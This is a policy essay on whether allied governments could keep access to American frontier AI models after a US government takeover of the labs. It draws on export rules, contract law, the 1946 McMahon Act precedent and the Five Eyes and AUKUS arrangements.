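A customer can avoid remote shutdown by using an "air-gapped" system, which has no outside connection through which anyone could send the command. In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multimillion-dollar contract to supply one to NATO's communications agency for classified work at the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. The system has no link to the internet or to Google's public cloud. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* notes that Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a similar deal several months earlier.

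Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* describes the product as a "sovereign cloud in a box." It can run ordinary software and includes Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications. Google promises that the data will stay under the agency's direct control and within NATO territory. That is probably true in everyday operation, because the machines accept no remote instructions, including from Google.

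However, a buyer that controls its data may still not control the model. A supplier can encrypt the weights so that they work only inside approved hardware. NATO would then have the file but could not run it on other machines. The software may also need a license key or security certificate that expires. If the key lasted a year, a state-owned Google could end the service within a year by not renewing the key. A buyer should therefore ask for a key that never expires, or for several years of keys in advance, before it asks where the data will be stored.

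Updates are the weakest point, because they have to come from outside. Each one gives the supplier a chance to ask for a new concession, and a supplier under government orders could send a model that performs slightly worse on certain tasks or behaves in ways the customer would not want. Testing each version on the customer's own tasks and keeping the previous one can limit this risk. But a ministry that uses the model for network defense cannot refuse updates for long.

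Google is also unusual in making the model, the cloud software and the system that manages the machines. Buying all three from one company is simpler, but a takeover of Google would affect all of them. A NATO agency that used Google's cloud with another company's model would have more contracts to manage, but it would have a better chance of keeping either the cloud or the model if Washington took over only one of the companies.

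Downloaded open weights give the customer the most control. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 under a license that lets anyone use, copy and change them indefinitely. A government that took over OpenAI could stop it from releasing a successor, but could not retrieve the copies already on servers in Oslo or Seoul. It might see little reason to allow another release, because it could not offer access to public weights as a favor or withdraw it as a punishment. Allies that rely on American open-weight models would then still have models that worked well, but would have to make any improvements themselves.

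### The diffusion rule

The US government has produced one detailed plan for where the weights of advanced American models could go. The Biden administration published it in its last days, in January 2025, as a regulation known as the diffusion rule. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to send the most advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on the recipient and the country. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it.

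The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, faced almost no limits on chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get no advanced chips. Most of the world was in between and could buy chips up to a cap. This middle group included the UAE and India and, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal. Poland and Portugal are NATO members, so the rule capped chips even for some countries that the United States has a treaty commitment to help defend.

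For most countries in the middle, the cap was equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. A country could double that by signing an agreement with Washington. A single company could also buy about 1,700 a year without a license. Large cloud providers could exceed the national caps if they met strict security and reporting requirements. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the favored countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle. The first phase of Stargate UAE would be about five times the ordinary cap, so only a cloud provider allowed to exceed the caps could have built it.

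The control on weights depended instead on who held them. It applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that, outside the embargoed countries, only companies headquartered in the favored group could store the weights, and only in data centers that met standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* adds that the location of a company's ultimate parent also counted, and that the exporter had to make sure the storage site met the standards.

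Under the headquarters test, an American or German company could have stored a frontier model in a sufficiently secure Warsaw data center without applying for a license, while a Polish company next door would have needed one. Commerce evidently gave more weight to whether a friendly government could supervise the company than to whether the data center was in a friendly country. This gave German companies an advantage, because they could hold weights themselves if an American lab agreed to provide them.

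No lab had to agree, though, because the rule dealt with theft and diversion and left supply to the market. According to its text, some risk remained even with an approved user in an allied country with strong export controls, and the risk might be greatest for the newest and largest models, but American developers might also need to keep models in foreign data centers to serve customers there well. A government that owned the labs would face the same choice between protecting the models and serving foreign customers well.

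The Carnegie Endowment says any such policy must balance three aims: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage over other countries. It considered what would happen if Washington pursued only control and tried to keep nearly all advanced chips at home. It linked this option to a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which would need to gather chips as the original gathered uranium. A takeover in its strictest form might look much like this.

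Carnegie's reasons for opposing that strategy show what allies could bargain with. American companies need electricity that Australia, Canada and Norway can supply. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that China needs to produce advanced chips, and could stop cooperating with American limits on selling it. In the worst case, Carnegie warned, they could loosen existing restrictions and let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Because that would hurt them too, they would be unlikely to do it over a late model release, but the threat would be more believable if the US government cut them off altogether.

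### A slow repeal

Commerce never enforced the diffusion rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with a simpler one. The press release did not repeal the rule, though many accounts treat it as the repeal. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

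Commerce sent a final replacement rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule mostly about China. (That rule refers to "SI," for "Super Intelligence," because an executive order had told agencies to use the term in place of "AI.") For the 18 months before the repeal, an allied company that wanted to store American weights had to rely on a promise not to enforce the law on the books.

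Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule removed the special export classification for model weights. No published American rule now specifies which allies may hold a frontier model's weights or how securely they must hold them. This probably makes it easier for a willing lab to install a model abroad than it would have been under the diffusion rule, but it also leaves the ally with no published rule to cite if officials object. The June order against Anthropic showed that Commerce could act by private letter without using the weights classification.

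Commerce replaced some of the old chip controls with narrower ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. This encourages such countries to use American cloud regions, where an American company owns the machines and the US government could reach them after taking over the labs.

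The same rule requires a license for chips going to any data center, including one in an allied country, that will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator also needs a license. A European operator therefore still needs American permission to serve certain customers years after buying its chips.

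Hosted models are a partial exception to this tightening. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule narrows but does not entirely overturn Commerce's old position that remote use of hosted software is not an export. Foreign customers can therefore still argue, as critics of the June order did, that such use is not an export, although that argument did not keep Anthropic's models running.

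### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, while his administration was withdrawing the limits, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI to other countries. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists the layers every package had to include: chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and services such as cloud computing. Companies would apply in groups, and officials would offer the winning packages to foreign buyers from what the department called a "menu," according to CyberScoop.

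The AI exports program started slowly, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the start as sometimes confused. The Commerce Department took applications from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Companies were finishing their proposals to supply foreigners with American models in the same weeks that the government had barred foreigners from two of the best. Kerry wrote that the administration had set fire to its own strategy. By Kerry's count, some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

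On November 16, 2026, Commerce chose 33 groups for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the groups, with several leading more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. Selected groups get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licenses, and priority referrals for federal financing, but no guaranteed sale. On November 30, a second route opened for applications from companies pursuing a particular deal. These companies no longer have to offer every layer.

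These benefits go mainly to the seller, and most of them end when the buyer signs. The published descriptions include no promise to foreign governments that the model will still be available a year later. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft and stop using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A guarantee of continued service would be a good test of whether the administration had taken that advice, because no company can offer a guarantee that binds the government.

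*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the chosen packages. Salesforce, which sells business software, will provide AI agents on its own cloud system, using its own models and those of other companies. If the government took over one of those other companies, a ministry that had bought the package could lose its best model while keeping the rest of the product. The ministry might not have a contract with the lab that cut it off. Stan also mentions reports that the administration will soon name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "national champions," which would bring these suppliers closer to the government while it promotes them abroad.

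Federal financing could give buyers a little protection. If an American agency had lent a country the money for its data center, Washington would risk not being repaid if it made the center useless. After a takeover, the government could be lender, licensing authority and supplier in the same deal. The buyer would then have only one party to persuade, which could make a deal quicker to reach but leave the buyer with no other party to negotiate with if it broke down.

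### What a contract can promise

After the June order, HSF Kramer advised companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans in case they suddenly lost access to a model. Most companies' contracts will protect the supplier. Standard terms for cloud and AI services usually allow the supplier to suspend service when the law requires it. Many also excuse failures caused by government action and cap damages at roughly what the customer paid over a recent period. A customer who has paid in advance may get a refund for the unused part. If a hospital pays €1 million for a year and loses the service after three months, a refund of €750,000 will not cover the cost of rebuilding its systems around another model.

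Government ownership would complicate clauses that excuse a lab for complying with the law. A private lab that obeys an export order is complying with the law, but if a lab's government directors choose to send its capacity elsewhere without an order, they are making a business decision that the clause should not excuse. On paper, a foreign customer might therefore be in a stronger position against a state-owned lab than against a private one. But the government could quickly remove that advantage by issuing a formal order, and its lawyers would have good reason to suggest it.

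Change-of-control clauses offer allied customers limited protection because they typically let a customer leave if the supplier gets a new owner, and these customers want to stay. The clauses may also not apply, since a government can direct a private lab without buying shares in it. A customer could ask for a clause that defines control to include government direction and grants rights such as several months' notice, a longer supply of license keys, or permission to keep running the installed model. Only the license keys and the permission would help much if the government overrode the notice period.

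Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers. In April 2025, it promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The backup is the more valuable promise in a takeover, because a company under government control is unlikely to sue the government. Nobody has announced a similar deposit of a frontier model's weights. A lab could probably make one now that Commerce has dropped the weights classification, but the copy of its most valuable asset would be an attractive target for spies.

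As a customer, the US government has more bargaining power than an allied government usually has alone. HSF Kramer reports that Washington has proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys as it chooses. Allied governments might have more leverage if several of them bought together and insisted on the same terms.

### Could a foreign customer sue?

A foreign company that lost access because of an American order would have difficulty challenging it in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. The company could then argue only that officials exceeded the statute, as Legion claimed in June, or violated the Constitution. But the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights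 under the Constitution. A foreign company would do better to sue through an American subsidiary or support a suit by an American customer with the same complaint.

Foreign customers are also unlikely to be compensated. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918 and told it not to honor a contract with a buyer named Omnia. Omnia had agreed on a price below the market and sued for what it had lost. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. If Washington requisitioned all of a lab's computing capacity for military work, a foreign bank with a three-year contract would be in much the same position.

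The bank would also find it hard to recover damages from the lab. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with an order under that law. If the lab became part of a government agency, the bank could bring a contract claim in the US Court of Federal Claims, which is open to foreigners whose own countries let Americans sue their governments. The government could answer that it broke the contract through a general public measure, for which it is not liable as a contracting party. Courts have been more skeptical of that defense when the measure was aimed at the government's own contracts.

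European customers may find it easier to sue an Irish subsidiary than the American parent company, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irish subsidiaries for much of their European business. An Irish court would not have to apply the American law that protects the parent, and most allied countries deny foreign states immunity in ordinary commercial disputes. A customer might therefore win damages and collect them from the subsidiary's assets in Europe. The customer could get the model back only if the weights were on a machine within the court's reach and someone there knew how to run them.

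## Britain's exclusion from American nuclear research, 1946–1958

During the Second World War, Britain had two secret agreements with President Roosevelt on sharing atomic research, a stronger commitment than a commercial contract. It also sent some of its best physicists to work on the American bomb. In 1946 Congress placed the technology under a government commission and made it a crime to share most of it with foreigners, including the British. Full cooperation resumed twelve years later. This is the clearest case of a close ally losing access to a technology once the US government controlled it.

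### The wartime agreements

Britain was ahead at first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, when everyone had assumed tons. Roosevelt proposed joint work in October 1941, but Churchill did not reply until December, and the two projects stayed separate. By the following summer the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger. Within months the Americans had stopped sharing most of what they knew. British officials looked into building a bomb alone, estimated that it would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and decided to approach the Americans again.

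Churchill appealed directly to Roosevelt, and on August 19, 1943, they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. The agreement provided for "full and effective interchange" in scientific research, but it left the exchange of information on the design and operation of large plants to whatever arrangements a joint committee might approve. It also let the president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. Even at the height of the alliance, then, Britain had no clear right to learn how to build the plants, which was the knowledge it would need most after the war.

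A second agreement, made at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, was more generous. Full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. But Roosevelt died the next April, and American officials could not find their copy. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* included a photograph of the British copy, which a "trusted officer" had flown out to the Potsdam conference. The American copy turned up years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the project, had to do with naval guns or boiler tubes.

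In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a document calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy, but they soon disagreed about what that meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum written by Arneson in the early 1950s, reports that Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and had earned help with its plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. A longer memorandum from the same talks gave his position some support, because it limited cooperation to basic research.

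Arneson records that American officials also had security doubts about helping Britain build its planned plutonium-producing reactors, because the country was so exposed to attack. One could raise the same objection to the campus in Abu Dhabi.

### What Congress did, and why

Senator Brien McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1. The act, reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976), gave a five-member Atomic Energy Commission the government's fissionable material, weapons, plants and technical information. It also created a category, "restricted data," that covered almost all information about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. An American who passed such data to a British colleague to help Britain risked 20 years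 in prison. The act barred exchanges on industrial uses until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed.

The act recognized international agreements only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or were approved by Congress after the act became law. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements met neither condition, so they did not override the act. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

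Congress mainly debated whether soldiers or civilians should run the program. It paid little attention to allies and did not intend the bill to punish Britain. In February 1946, the public learned that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal. Conservatives in Congress responded by tightening the bill, and a section once titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information."

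Congress also did not know about the agreements it was overriding. Disclosure in 1946 might have led Congress to buy Britain out of its rights more politely, but it would probably not have saved them. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement, but that is hard to believe. When the congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs, and they pressed Truman to get rid of it. In a September 1949 poll, 72 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England.

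The secrecy of the agreements still hurt Britain, because no member of Congress had a reason to defend them and Britain could not publicly complain that the United States had broken its word. Britain's early access to AI models, which it regained informally in October 2026, has a similar weakness, since a later Congress could legislate without knowing or caring what officials had said to each other.

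### Britain builds a bomb

On January 8, 1947, a week after the act took effect, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued the previous autumn that Britain needed one whatever it cost, partly because he was tired of how his American counterpart talked to him.

Exclusion from American research probably did more to make the British bomb slow and expensive to build than to make Britain want it. Resentment of the McMahon Act certainly helped bring the bomb about, but Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before the act passed. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, thought the idea of an independent deterrent was already well entrenched in 1943.

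Britain's bomb project drew on wartime experience. Four members of the British wartime mission had led groups at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and William Penney, who had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air, took charge of the British design. The British had to fill the gaps in their knowledge themselves, notably in how to work plutonium metal. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he discovered that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project, mostly without Parliament's knowledge. That was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, or a seventh of the nearly $2 billion the Americans had spent during the war.

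Britain also had uranium ore that Washington needed. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so ore piled up there while the American program ran short. Arneson acknowledges that when the United States reopened talks in November 1947, it aimed to obtain the British stockpile and a bigger share of ore from the Belgian Congo.

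The result was the modus vivendi of January 7, 1948, a limited arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its veto over the bomb, and the United States went on to receive most of the ore. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, within the narrow limits of US law. Britain got little for its best bargaining asset, but it was in a weak position to hold out because Congress was debating the Marshall Plan and Britain badly needed the money.

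The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Excluding British scientists had not prevented Soviet espionage. Britain and the United States began discussing closer cooperation, but the talks collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from its Los Alamos mission, in early 1950 for passing secrets to Moscow.

In 1951, Congress slightly relaxed the restrictions on sharing nuclear information through Public Law 235. The Atomic Energy Commission could share some data on reactors and on producing fissionable material if its members agreed unanimously, the National Security Council recommended it in writing, the president approved, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 30 days' notice. The amendment expressly excluded data on weapon design.

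Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952. British leaders hoped the test would restore the partnership. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful, which made the British bomb look out of date.

### How cooperation came back

In July 1954 the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. The first tests, in the Pacific in the spring of 1957, fell short of what the designers wanted. A test on November 8 succeeded, and another in April 1958 yielded about 3 megatons.

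The United States had meanwhile begun to relax its restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it to tell allies some facts about the size and effects of American weapons. In 1957 it agreed to supply nuclear bombs for British aircraft under Project E, but American personnel kept custody of them. This was a little like hosted access to an AI model, because the Royal Air Force could plan around the bombs but could not take them apart or use them without American consent.

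On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which suggested that its missiles might soon reach the United States. Within a week, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. They met in Washington later that month, and Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. The change became law on July 2, 1958, according to Udell's list of amendments. The two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it took effect on August 4.

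Historians disagree about how much Britain's own weapons helped bring about the amendment. In 1963 Richard Gott tied it to the development of the British deterrent. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) takes much the same view, noting that cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could make a bomb. The chronology fits this explanation poorly. Britain proved that it could make an atomic bomb in 1952 but got very little American cooperation in return, and Eisenhower made his promise about two weeks before the first fully successful British hydrogen-bomb test.

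Accounts that emphasize Sputnik explain the timing better, since the satellite made Americans want allied scientists and bases. But Sputnik frightened every NATO member, and only Britain received weapon designs, because the 1958 amendment allowed the exchange of design information only with a country that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The congressional committee said that a handful of tests would not be enough. Its members expected a qualifying country to have laboratories, factories and trained staff, and they had Britain in mind.

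Diplomacy also mattered, mostly because Macmillan and Eisenhower had known each other since the war and Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act unfair to Britain. But he had been president since January 1953, and his sympathy alone had not moved Congress. The most convincing reading is that British weapons made Britain eligible and Sputnik led Congress to act. If Britain had waited for a crisis without building weapons, it would probably have got only custody arrangements like Project E.

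Under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, Britain received American weapon designs, bought a submarine reactor, and from 1962 tested its own devices in Nevada. But Britain also became dependent on the United States again. In 1962 the United States canceled Skybolt, a missile Britain had been counting on, and Macmillan had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles instead. Later governments kept renewing the agreement and made it indefinite in 2024.

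The current statute, published on govinfo, the US government's document service, also keeps the default set in 1946, which forbids exchanging restricted data with other nations unless a specific exception applies. Under a neighboring section, a partner qualifies for military cooperation only if it is making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense.

### Using the comparison for AI

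Several writers have compared frontier AI with the bomb. *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* argues that the McMahon Act is a better match for the June 2026 order than the old American controls on encryption, because AI is more powerful than encryption and the United States has a clear lead in it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a more hopeful lesson from the wartime period in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which suggests something like the Quebec Agreement for democracies that develop superintelligence together.

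The comparison shows how little past friendship protects an ally. Axios wrote in July that shared values and security interests had held American alliances together for decades but were no longer enough under Trump. They did not prevent Britain's exclusion in 1946 either, a year after the two countries had won a war together. Attlee's cables to Truman achieved about as little as Britain's weekend of lobbying in June 2026.

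The cutoff under the McMahon Act lasted far longer than the one in June, probably in large part because it was a statute rather than an agency order. The Commerce Department imposed the June order by letter and withdrew it 18 days later. Truman could not have withdrawn an act of Congress, and Eisenhower needed more than five years to get it changed, succeeding only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. An ally worried about a takeover therefore has more reason to watch for a bill in Congress than for another letter. The bills of 2026 have been about American jobs, wealth and safety, and a clause on foreign access could be added to one of them with as little thought for allies as Congress gave in 1946.

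Britain tested its first atomic bomb a little over seven years after the United States did, and its first successful hydrogen bomb five years after. Britain could tolerate those delays because an old bomb can still destroy a city, so even a few can deter a rival that has better ones. AI models lose their military value faster, especially in network defense. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5, and at that pace a five-year delay would put an ally 20 releases behind.

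Britain's scientists came home with much of what they had learned. Allied countries could hope for something similar after a takeover, since American labs employ many foreigners and Google DeepMind does much of its work in London. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic*, thinks Washington could not keep up a ban on foreigners for long because the labs depend on them so heavily. She is right about a ban that covers staff, but the government's second letter in June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 while allied governments still could not. The 1946 act similarly required an FBI investigation of anyone who worked with restricted data, and its text did not exclude foreign-born staff as such. A state-controlled lab could keep its British engineers, clear them one at a time, and forbid them to share anything with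 the British government.

Uranium was scarce in 1947, but Britain had a claim to half of the new supply and could build its own reactors. Advanced AI chips are harder to obtain independently, because American companies design most of them and few countries can make them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in the same Economist article, asks whether an administration that had just refused an ally access to Fable would sell it enough chips to train a copy. It probably would not, at least not knowingly. Allies can bargain with assets such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Norwegian electricity, but Britain's experience suggests that they should be careful what they accept in exchange. Britain gave up a physical stockpile for promises of information, and American law then limited how much it received. A country in that position today would do better to ask for chips delivered to its own territory,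 or model weights it can run itself.

The comparison is weakest for the civilian market. In 1946 nobody was selling atomic power, so closing off the industrial side cost American companies almost nothing. A government that took over the AI labs would give up a great deal of foreign revenue by doing the same.

Foreign customers can also turn to other suppliers, which Britain could not do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that American export controls cannot restrict them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly against treating AI like a weapon to be contained. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs fall too quickly for governments to stop the spread.

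These objections are stronger against a McMahon Act for all of AI than against a law covering only the few most capable models, which have fewer users, bring in less revenue and worry security agencies most. Even when allies lost Mythos 5 in June 2026, they kept Mythos Preview, the April model. Under a narrower law, an ally might keep the models its schools and businesses use and have supervised access to an older model for defense, much as the RAF had American bombs under Project E, but learn nothing about how the newest models work.

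Congress could also copy the condition it set in 1958 and share the newest models only with countries that had made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain met that condition for nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, it would reward countries for duplicating American work at great expense, and if the gap kept growing, there might be no country that qualified. Britain's AI Security Institute regained early access without a frontier model of its own, which suggests that useful testing may be a cheaper way to qualify.

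## Five Eyes and AUKUS as channels for sharing AI

In March 1946, the United States and Britain signed a secret agreement on intercepting and decoding foreign messages. Five months later, the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and nuclear cooperation took twelve years to recover. The signals agreement has lasted eighty years and grew into Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A newer pact, AUKUS, joins the United States, Britain and Australia in developing military technology. If Washington took over the labs and classified their best models, allied governments would probably ask for them through these two channels, because both already handle secrets.

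### What Five Eyes members owe each other

The 1946 agreement, which the two governments published in 2010, sets different rules for sharing results and methods. Each side promised the other the results of its work on foreign communications, such as intercepted messages and translations, and could exclude a subject only with the other's consent. They also promised to exchange methods, but either side could withhold a method if its "special interests" required it and it notified the other. An AI model that breaks codes is closer to a method than a result, so under the original terms Britain would have a better claim to the model's findings than to the model itself.

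The agreement covers only communications intelligence, and either government can end it by giving notice. It also bars each side from giving the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents. Canada joined through a separate agreement in 1949, and Australia and New Zealand became full partners in 1956.

Today, American agencies mark classified reports to show which countries may see them. A report marked "REL TO USA, FVEY" can go to all five members, while one marked "NOFORN" cannot be shared with any foreigner. The agency that produced the intelligence also controls whether recipients may pass it on. If the National Security Agency (NSA) tells Britain about a hacking campaign against German hospitals, Britain needs the NSA's permission to tell Germany.

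Officials choose these markings report by report, so membership gives no general right to American intelligence. CBS News reported in August 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had ordered agencies to withhold information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks from every foreign partner, including the other four members. That November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the story.

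A Five Eyes member can also have reduced access to US intelligence for a long time. After New Zealand refused visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the mid-1980s, the United States cut back the intelligence it supplied and did not fully restore it for more than two decades, although New Zealand remained in the partnership throughout.

### Findings, use and the model itself

If the US government controlled a frontier model, it could run the model itself and share the findings with an ally, let the ally's staff use the model on American-controlled machines, or give the ally the weights. Sharing findings would be the easiest to arrange because Five Eyes agencies already do it every day.

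There is some precedent for Washington trading a sensitive tool to a country outside Five Eyes. In 2013, the NSA agreed to give Germany's domestic intelligence agency a copy of XKeyscore, its software for searching intercepted communications. In return, the German agency promised to share as much relevant data as it could, according to documents that Die Zeit published in 2015. The NSA would be much more reluctant to share a frontier model's weights, because a thief could use them for almost anything, while XKeyscore is useful mainly to someone who already intercepts a lot of communications.

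Giving allied staff supervised use of the model looks like the natural compromise, but the Americans running the machines could see every question. An Australian analyst who asked about a trade negotiation with Washington would reveal what Canberra was worried about. It is also unclear who would count as the originator of an answer. If an American model's output counted as American intelligence, Australia might need permission to share its own analysis with Indonesia. The governments would need to settle that before their analysts rely on the model.

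### AUKUS and the 2024 export rules

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI, quantum computing, cyber operations and undersea systems.

The AUKUS countries have already shared AI models on a small scale. In a trial in England in April 2023, drones from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. The teams retrained the models during the flight and exchanged them between countries. Each model did only one specialized job, so sharing them put nobody's commercial lead at risk and gave the partners little they could use elsewhere.

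In 2024, the United States relaxed two sets of export rules for Britain and Australia. In April, the Commerce Department removed most license requirements for goods with both civilian and military uses. From September 1, the State Department let approved organizations in the three countries exchange most weapons, technical data and defense services without a license, except for technologies on an exclusion list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that the three governments committed to widening this license-free trade at a later meeting in Singapore.

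The easing did not protect British and Australian users in June 2026, because Commerce's letter to Anthropic overrode it.

A takeover could make the State Department's exemption more useful. The department controls arms exports, and general-purpose models don't normally count as arms. If a state-controlled lab built a version specifically for military use, that version might fall under the arms rules, and approved British and Australian organizations could then receive it without a license. Officials could prevent this by adding the model to the exclusion list, and the exemption wouldn't require the lab to share it. Canada has its own, older exemption from the arms rules, but New Zealand has no equivalent.

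Pillar II has so far produced more procedures than equipment. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defense think tank ASPI, credits it with important mechanisms for cooperation but says governments will judge it by what it delivers. Pillar II's first signature project concerns uncrewed undersea systems. Four suppliers will share £3 million in a related competition, too little to fund much work on a frontier model. According to Shephard's *Five years on*, the likely next priorities are common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare.

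Other arrangements overlap with AUKUS. American law treats companies in all five Five Eyes countries as part of one "national technology and industrial base," but British policymakers now pay more attention to AUKUS and to direct deals with Washington, according to the United States Studies Centre. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes one such deal from September 2026, a partnership between the two defense ministries' AI offices to work on systems for protecting sea lanes and airspace. The article came out a day before the news that the White House had asked American labs to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so close military cooperation evidently did not help the institute.

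### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a research platform. Four months later, *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) argued that the United States had built the computing platform Pillar II was missing and then kept its allies out.

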